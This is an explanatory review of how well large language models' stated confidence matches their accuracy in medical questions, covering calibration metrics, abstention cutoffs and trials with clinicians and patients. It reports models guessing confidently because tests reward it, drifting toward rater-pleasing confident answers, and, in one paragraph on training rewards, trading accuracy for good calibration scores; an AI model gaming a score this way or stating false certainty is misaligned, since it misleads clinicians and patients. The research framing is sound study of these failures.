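The easiest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask it for a number from 0 to 100. The model writes this number as it writes any other text, by predicting the next token. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that the number reflects how likely the answer is to be right. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) found that models mostly chose multiples of five between 80 and 100, possibly imitating how people express confidence.

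A developer can also read the probability that the model gave its answer. Before it writes "B" on a multiple-choice question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, including "A", "C" and "D". These probabilities are most useful when the whole answer is a single letter. In a written treatment plan, many of them reflect the choice of words more than the choice of treatment. Reasoning models are also harder to assess, because they have often named the answer in their chain of thought before they write the final letter, which then looks nearly certain. Some companies also withhold token probabilities. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5 for their 2026 paper, *When Confidence Fails*.

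Repeated sampling means asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers recommend scanning the man's aorta, the confidence is 80%. This also works for free text if a person or another model can judge which answers mean the same thing. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

A model's stated confidence and its token probability can differ widely for the same answer. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct option from a set of questions, Llama-3-8B's stated confidence averaged 97%, while its token probability averaged 28%, barely above the 25% that an even split across four options would give.

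A confident tone is different from these figures, because a model can write "he needs a scan now" or "I would lean towards a scan" with the same underlying probability. Neither sentence contains a testable number. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which tested older models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found that 88.4% of the worst-rated errors came with high stated confidence. The models presented false information in an authoritative tone, and their stated certainty barely correlated with their accuracy (0.124 at most).

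### Calibration error and the Brier score

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right.

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort a model's *n* answers into *M* groups by confidence, often ten groups. They find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

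*ECE = (n₁/n) |accuracy₁ − confidence₁| + … + (n_M/n) |accuracy_M − confidence_M|*

The Brier score looks at each answer separately. If *cᵢ* is the confidence in answer *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then:

*Brier score = [(c₁ − y₁)² + … + (cₙ − yₙ)²] / n*

Lower is better for both calibration error and the Brier score. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right. Its calibration error is 0.20, the gap between 90% confidence and 70% accuracy. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25. The model would have got the same Brier score by stating 50% every time. If it had stated 70%, its calibration error would have been zero and its Brier score 0.21.

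But a model that states 70% for all ten answers doesn't help a doctor decide which ones to check. Another model might state 95% for its seven right answers and 85% for its three wrong ones. It would be overconfident, averaging 92% when only 70% of its answers are right, but a doctor who checked every answer below 90% would catch all three errors. Researchers usually measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking, because a developer can adjust the confidence numbers after seeing how a model performs, but this adjustment can't separate right and wrong answers that have the same number.

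The Brier score reflects accuracy and ranking as well as calibration, so the model with the better Brier score can have the worse calibration error. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, a test on diseases that cause blisters in the mouth, Claude had a better Brier score than Gemini (0.047 against 0.056) but a worse calibration error (0.251 against 0.083).

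### Models of 2023 and 2024

Early medical studies found that a model's stated confidence was almost useless for judging whether its answer was right. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, now several generations old, on 655 questions from specialist licensing exams and two GPT-4 rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965. The models averaged 76.1% confidence when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Weaker models tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B, which was right 46% of the time, was slightly more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

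Omar and colleagues found that the largest gap between a model's confidence when right and when wrong was only about six points, for Llama-3-70B (59.5% and 53.6%). GPT-4o was underconfident on their test, with 63% average confidence and 73.8% accuracy, but Tahermazandarani and colleagues found it overconfident, with 90.9% confidence and 78.4% accuracy. The two studies used different questions and also asked for confidence differently. Omar and colleagues had each model divide 100 points among the four options, while Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked only for confidence in the chosen answer. Whether a model appears underconfident or overconfident can therefore depend partly on how researchers ask for its confidence.

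Bentegeac and colleagues compared nine models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on 2,522 MedQA questions. For every model, token probability was better than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Five of the models appear below.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 |
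| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

These models' token probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that was mostly missing from the confidence figures they wrote. The probabilities were still too high overall, and their scale varies between models. *TCMQA* (2026), a test on traditional Chinese medicine, measured how strongly each model preferred its chosen option over the alternatives. A stronger preference meant higher accuracy in every model family, but the same strength of preference indicated much more certainty in some families than in others. A hospital that changed models would therefore have to reset the confidence level that triggers a warning.

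### GPT-5 and later models

Models' stated confidence matches their accuracy better now than it did then. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 MedMCQA questions from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered and explained its choice, then rated its certainty in a second step.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
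|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident. Calibration also varied by specialty, with an average error of 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident.

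Chance accounts for some of these errors. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 90% confidence to 100 answers, the number it got right would typically differ from 90 by two or three, and splitting the answers into several groups would add to the apparent error. A model that is right more often than it claims also has a calibration error, so an error of 0.10 doesn't imply at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten, as Boie and colleagues say it does.

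On 500 other MedMCQA questions, Tahermazandarani and colleagues found GPT-5 slightly underconfident, with 80.9% confidence and 82.8% accuracy. Wrong answers given with high confidence (0.8 or above) made up 3.4% of all GPT-5's answers and 18.0% of GPT-4o's. Mistral-7B, a small open model, got half of the questions wrong, nearly always with high confidence.

A model can do well on average and still be overconfident in a dangerous kind of case. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was right every time in most of the test conditions, while stating only 75% to 85% confidence. But when a patient had signs of both Alzheimer's disease and depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 72.8%. Nine trials are very few, but the pattern is worrying because doctors are most likely to want a second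 opinion on patients whose findings support two competing diagnoses, like the man with chest pain.

The newest model in these medical tests is GPT-5.5. In *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), it answered 1,373 questions from MetaMedQA, the version of MedQA with added options such as "I don't know". It was right 84.9% of the time with an average confidence of 91.2%, and its AUROC was 0.82. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.112. Stating 84.9% for every answer would have scored 0.128, so the good score came mostly from high accuracy and only a little from lower confidence on doubtful answers. GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model, scored 0.318, worse than the 0.246 it would have got by always stating its own accuracy.

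On general questions, newer models differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports calibration errors from 0.067 for GPT-5 to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the human tester did better than any model. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. Across models from six companies, 72% of wrong answers had a confidence of at least 80.

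On an unusual task, confidence can also fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to identify an author's age group from a written answer. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so stated confidence was a better indicator of which model had answered than of whether the answer was correct. Good calibration on medical exams may therefore not carry over to tasks unlike those exams.

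### Questions that have no right answer

Some questions can't be answered from the information available, and a model should identify them. When the correct option was missing, GPT-5.5 detected this in 67.8% of cases, compared with 19.1% for GPT-4.1 nano. It identified 56.2% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 25.9%. These results suggest that Griot and colleagues were too sweeping when they argued in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that language models lack the awareness of their own limits that reliable medical reasoning requires, or at least that their claim no longer holds for the best models. GPT-5.5 still missed over two fifths of the unanswerable questions, even though its calibration error on the whole set was only 0.062.

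Tahermazandarani and colleagues got worse results when they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose it only 19.2% of the time, and GPT-4o 38.2%. But the new option was often untrue, because removing a drug from a list doesn't remove any information about the patient. A model that knew which drug was missing would have had no accurate option to choose, so "None of the above" would have been a fairer test.

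GPT-5's confidence was more informative than its choices. Its average confidence fell from 80.9% to 69.1% when the correct options were missing. More than three quarters of its wrong answers had a confidence below 80%, so a system that sent every answer below that level to a doctor would have caught most of the errors. GPT-4o chose the "insufficient information" option twice as often as GPT-5, but it was highly confident in more than two thirds of its wrong answers.

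In the same study, Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. The models' confidence hardly changed, which the researchers count as a failure. However, the note was untrue, because the questions still contained all their original details. Accuracy hardly changed either, so GPT-5's confidence should have stayed about the same, as it did.

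### Why models make confident errors

The best-known explanation is that models learn to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, and published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), in *Nature*. They trace the problem to two stages of development.

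During the first stage, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that this would produce false statements even if the training text contained no errors. They compare writing a true statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid, on a mixture of half valid statements and half false ones. A model can act as the judge by accepting any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. The two error rates are then linked:

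*rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − V/E − δ*

*V* is the number of valid statements and *E* is the much larger number of plausible false ones, so *V/E* is usually small. The last term, *δ*, measures a form of miscalibration, and ordinary training on text keeps it small. A model that can't distinguish true statements of some kind from false ones must therefore produce false ones when it generates text.

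For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. A side-effect rate from one small trial is a similar fact, but the standard use of metformin appears so often that errors about it should be rare.

A calibrated model can still make confident errors, because the calibration is in its probabilities and the reader sees only the text. If someone's birthday was not in the training data, the model may correctly give each date a tiny probability, but when it has to write a date, it picks one and states it as flatly as it would a fact that appeared in the data a thousand times.

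Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If the chance of being right is *p*, guessing scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and MedQA is scored the same way. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

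Training for a helpful tone adds to the problem. After the first stage of training, developers have people or other models rate answers, then train the model to produce answers like the ones rated highly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if raters also prefer long and confident answers, the model will learn to invent detail. Guessing explains why a model answers when it should decline, and training on ratings helps explain why the guess sounds so sure. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, which fits both explanations.

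### Objections to the guessing account

Some theorists think that better tests can't solve the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid ever stating a falsehood by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions are compatible if declining to answer doesn't count as an error. But such a program would be of little use to a doctor with an unusual patient.

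The theory about facts that appear only once also doesn't explain invented references, perhaps the most familiar false statements in medical answers. Authors, journals and databases repeat the titles of published papers, so the theory alone would predict few errors in them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store titles.

The evidence that tests cause guessing is indirect. Kalai and colleagues show that accuracy scores reward guessing, but they did not compare a model trained under the usual scoring with one trained under a different scoring. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that tests encourage guessing but do not directly cause false statements. Companies that compete on the same tests have also produced models with very different calibration, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5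 show, so their training choices must matter a good deal too.

Perhaps the account's biggest limitation for medicine is that it covers only models that are uncertain and answer anyway. A model that never connects the man's back pain with his aorta may have no uncertainty to report, and rewarding it for expressing uncertainty would not lead it to make that connection.

### When to withhold an answer

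Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, when confidence is too low. The right cutoff depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses nine and abstaining scores zero. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average:

*p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9*

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and abstaining earns none, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *L/(1 + L)*. This cutoff is 50% for a penalty of one, 75% for a penalty of three and 90% for a penalty of nine. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each test question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless.

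Bentegeac and colleagues' figures show how much GPT-4o can gain by abstaining. The table applies their rates to 1,000 questions and scores the results with the nine-point penalty. The cutoffs of 92% for stated confidence and almost 100% for token probability best separated right from wrong answers in their data.

| Policy | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Answers withheld | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
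| Answer everything | 890 | 110 | 0 | −100 |
| Answer if stated confidence is high | 587 | 29 | 384 | 326 |
| Answer if token probability is high | 703 | 14 | 283 | 577 |

Withholding answers with low token probability reduces the share of wrong answers among those given from 11% to 2%, but it blocks 187 right answers along with 96 wrong ones. The results would probably be somewhat worse on new questions, because the researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing these questions.

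Withholding an answer can also do harm, which a score of zero leaves out. If the delay loses *d* points, the cutoff falls to *(L − d)/(1 + L)*, or 80% when *L* is nine and *d* is one. For the man with chest pain, a bare "I don't know" would waste time that he may not have. The model would do better to withhold its recommendation about the drug and ask for the scan that would settle the question.

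The rule fails when confidence is miscalibrated. Suppose a wrong answer loses nine points, and a model states 91% confidence in each of ten answers, of which seven are right. At 91% accuracy it would gain slightly by answering, but it scores 7 − 27 = −20. An underconfident model withholds answers that would have raised its score. Current models answer too often even when they are told the penalty. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. All four abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of three and nine points they all scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

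A hospital could correct for miscalibration by testing a model on its own cases and finding the stated confidence at which 90% of answers are right. Boie and colleagues' results suggest the hospital would need to do this separately for each specialty.

Repeated sampling gauges a model's confidence without relying on the number it states. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Their scores imply that GPT-5's errors fell from about 44% of the questions to 14%, while its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. Claude Opus 4.5's errors fell only from about 30% to 20%. The check therefore missed about a third of GPT-5's errors and two thirds of Claude's.

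These errors remain because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. A model that always overlooks the man's unequal blood pressures, for example, will recommend the drug however often it is asked. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same wrong answer all 15 times to eight of the trick questions from Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, so a count of its answers would have indicated complete certainty. Bolla and colleagues' repeated runs showed that a model can also reach the same answer for different reasons. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* found that combining repeated answers about where patients' seizures began raised the models' measured confidence by 35%. Combining answers is designed to reduce random variation, so confidence should rise whether or not the diagnoses improve.

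Developers can also train models to abstain. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to answer only when its confidence is above a level the user sets. The method achieved good calibration and largely preserved the models' general abilities. But *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that, under badly designed rewards, models learned to report their confidence accurately at the expense of getting answers right. Accuracy fell most on harder questions, since a model can earn a good calibration score by giving a wrong answer and reporting low confidence in it.

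## What clinicians and patients do with the answers

The accuracy of a person using a model depends on how many of the model's errors they catch, as well as how many it makes. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and its users catch 60% of them, so 20 get through. A newer model makes only 25 errors in the same number of cases, but its users have come to trust it and catch just 20%. Patients are no better off, because 20 errors still get through.

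Users can also reject advice that was right. If *e* is the share of cases the model gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that users catch and correct, and *r* the share of right answers that users replace with wrong ones, then:

*final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r*

If the first model's users also replace 2% of its 950 right answers, they add 19 errors, for a total of 39. Testing the model alone measures only *e*, so researchers have to watch people use it to estimate the other two quantities.

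### Trials with doctors

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases, and half of the physicians had GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

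Later trials found more benefit. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one by Goh's group in which physicians with GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks than those without it, but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis as either a first or a second opinion. Neither trial showed that physicians with a model did better than the model alone. Written cases favour the model in this comparison because they already contain the findings a doctor would have to look for.

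These trials measured average performance, which can hide what happens when the advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan tested this with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

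The physicians who received flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. The effect was probably larger in the cases with flawed advice, because these averages include three cases where the advice was unaltered. If both groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted gap in the remaining cases was about 28 points.

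Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when the available evidence contradicts it, may not account for all of this gap. Some physicians would have missed the diagnosis unaided, and the flawed advice only failed to help them. The trial had no group without AI to show how many there were. The course evidently didn't make the physicians immune to bad advice, but because everyone took it, the trial can't show whether it helped.

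Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, could separate these possibilities because their physicians answered each question before seeing any advice. The 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering, they saw the answer and cited passages from CORA, a retrieval system running on the open model Llama 4 Scout, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of that gain may have come from thinking again, which the study can't rule out because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

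The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, changed 23 right answers to wrong ones and finished with 128 errors. In 61 of these errors, the physician had kept a wrong answer although CORA's was right. In 17, the physician had abandoned a right answer when CORA's was wrong. Physicians made each of these mistakes in about 35% of the cases where they could have made it, so rejecting good advice caused more errors than accepting bad advice only because CORA was usually right.

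### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician's first answer or only CORA's answer was right.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
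| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians tended to accept CORA's advice when its citations seemed supportive, whether the advice was right or wrong. No passage could have established a wrong answer from CORA, but a passage about the relevant disease or drug can look like support without settling the question. The physicians did use the citations with some success, since they nearly always resisted wrong advice when they found the passages unconvincing.

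The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't control which citations looked supportive. A physician already persuaded by CORA's answer may have rated the cited passages more generously because of it. Randomly pairing right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant and missing citations would show how much the citations themselves matter.

Earlier experiments give little reason to expect explanations to protect users from bad advice. Chanda and colleagues cite one in which heatmaps showing which parts of an image influenced an AI made radiologists quicker to defer to its diagnoses, both correct and incorrect. In another, citations raised people's stated trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked them at random. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate,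 and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Explanations seem to help people accept good advice more reliably than they help them reject bad advice.

### A second pair of eyes in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, has tested a model with real patients. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, and often work without a specialist to consult. As the clinician completes each part of the record, Penda's tool, AI Consult, automatically sends the notes to GPT-4o and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but doesn't have to follow.

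Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold until a yellow alert from the tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says about half of the tool's recommendations are helpful and the rest are seldom wrong.

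*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

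OpenAI funded this study, helped analyse it and chose the physicians who rated the records. Those physicians saw only what the clinicians had written, and a tool that prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes can improve the notes more than the care. The benefit looked larger when models rated the visits, and GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors. A model may rate notes more highly when another model from the same company has helped to shape them.

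Installing the tool alone changed clinicians' behaviour only slightly. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left red warnings unresolved in a slightly smaller share of visits than those for whom the tool ran invisibly. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed peer champions and showed each clinician how their own rate compared with their colleagues'. Unresolved warnings fell substantially. These measures probably made the tool more useful, but they also rewarded clinicians for resolving its warnings, including wrong ones.

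*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later, larger test of patient outcomes, which randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes death and unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

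After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, though the result was compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the raw count of failures was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment matters because the clinics contributed unequal numbers to the two groups. One had 329 patients in the tool group and 24 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. Neither the raw nor the adjusted result showed that patients did better with the tool. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people because treatment failures are rare in primary care.

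The tool did improve the records again. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts and ignored 23.2%. The experts thought the clinicians' response was justified in 28.4% of cases, so neglecting good advice looks like the more common problem at Penda.

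### Members of the public

Doctors usually know which findings to report to a model, but patients may not. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a 2026 study from Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios to act out. In one, a student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to say what care they would seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they had considered. Some talked to one of three models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

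| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Participants with a model correctly identified what care to seek less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The models alone averaged only 56.3% on that question, which limited how much they could help.

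Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant began by giving only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant, and participants were hardly better than chance at choosing among them. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

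Simulated patients did not reproduce these problems. When another model played the participant, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results for each scenario did not predict how well people would do. This is a reason to be cautious about the good results that MAI-DxO and other systems have had in simulated consultations.

The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. The models also date from 2024. In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had since addressed some of the concerns. Newer models may ask better questions, but only another trial with people would show whether that closes the gap.

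### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested how urgently it told people to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They used 16 variations of each of 60 scenarios, for a total of 960 interactions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, and it chose one that was too low in 52% of the emergencies.

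That percentage comes from 64 responses about two conditions. ChatGPT Health underestimated a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. After reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 of those responses right. Across all six conditions, it underestimated the emergency in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often it would fail in real emergencies, because the researchers chose which conditions to test.

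The asthma answers are more informative than the percentage. ChatGPT Health described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating as well", then reasoned that the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure and advised waiting. A reader who checked only whether the explanation mentioned the danger would have found no problem.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) also reports that alerts directing users to a suicide crisis line appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they would harm themselves. Ramaswamy and colleagues later told reviewers that the alerts were unpredictable in a follow-up with more scenarios. This is a weaker claim, but unpredictable alerts are still a serious fault.

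OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect normal use. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which users can answer follow-up questions. The researchers had told it to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information. The spokesperson also said that only a limited number of people had access to the product while the company worked on its safety.

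Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested that objection on five general models because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia. They wrote 17 scenarios and presented each both in the exam format and as a message a patient might send. Accuracy rose from 63.6% in the exam format to 70.1% with the patient-style messages. On the asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in free text. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

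The title overstates these results. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used Mount Sinai's exact prompts, which also required a letter answer, GPT-5.2 was right in all 16 versions of the asthma case, but Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only seven. Removing the exam instructions from those prompts helped some models and hurt others. The format clearly affects the result, but its effect depends on the model and the wording, and almost 30% of the answers to patient-style messages were still wrong. The retest gives reason to doubt the 52% figure, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe.

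### Prescriptions without a visit

In these studies, a person still decided what to do. A health authority could instead let an AI issue some prescriptions without a doctor's visit and have physicians review its work in stages. For example, an AI might prescribe for acne, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they were made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

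The short list limits the harm a bad choice can do. The review's ability to reveal an error depends on how common the error is. If an error affects a share *p* of patients, the chance that it occurs at least once among *n* patients is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| The error affects | Chance it occurs in the first 100 patients | Chance it occurs in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patient in 20 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
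| 1 patient in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 patient in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |

The physician also has to notice the error. If an error occurs in 1 in 100 patients, the chance of finding it among the first 100 is 63% if physicians catch every error, but 45% if they catch 60% of errors. Approving a long run of sensible prescriptions could also make a physician less attentive when a bad one appears.

Frequent, visible errors, such as a treatment that conflicts with a recorded allergy, should show up early. Errors that leave no trace in the record are harder to find. For example, doctors usually avoid some acne creams in pregnancy, but a prescription for one might look reasonable if the AI never asked about pregnancy. Doctors may recognize a rash mistaken for acne only when treatment fails weeks later, so the review would need to include follow-up with patients. An update to the model could also introduce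 new errors after the closest checking has ended.

### Ways of arranging human review

Showing clinicians the model's advice first saves time, but they may fix on its diagnosis before considering others. Asking for their judgement first preserves an independent opinion, though they may still abandon it. Chanda and colleagues' physicians committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, yet gave it up in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. The trial by Everett and colleagues found benefits from both orders.

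A model's answer can also change if it sees the clinician's opinion first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested models on 61 cases, either alone or after they received expert or deliberately misleading input from a clinician. The input could move the models toward either accurate or harmful recommendations.

Alerts that appear only when the model disagrees take less of a clinician's attention. Penda's first version of AI Consult gave advice only when clinicians requested it, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The later version checked every visit in the study but interrupted only for serious concerns. Penda had to adjust the threshold repeatedly, because clinicians begin to ignore a tool that warns them too often. A tool that alerts only on disagreement also gives no warning when the clinician and the model make the same mistake.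 If both took the man's chest pain for an ordinary heart attack, a green signal would falsely reassure the clinician.

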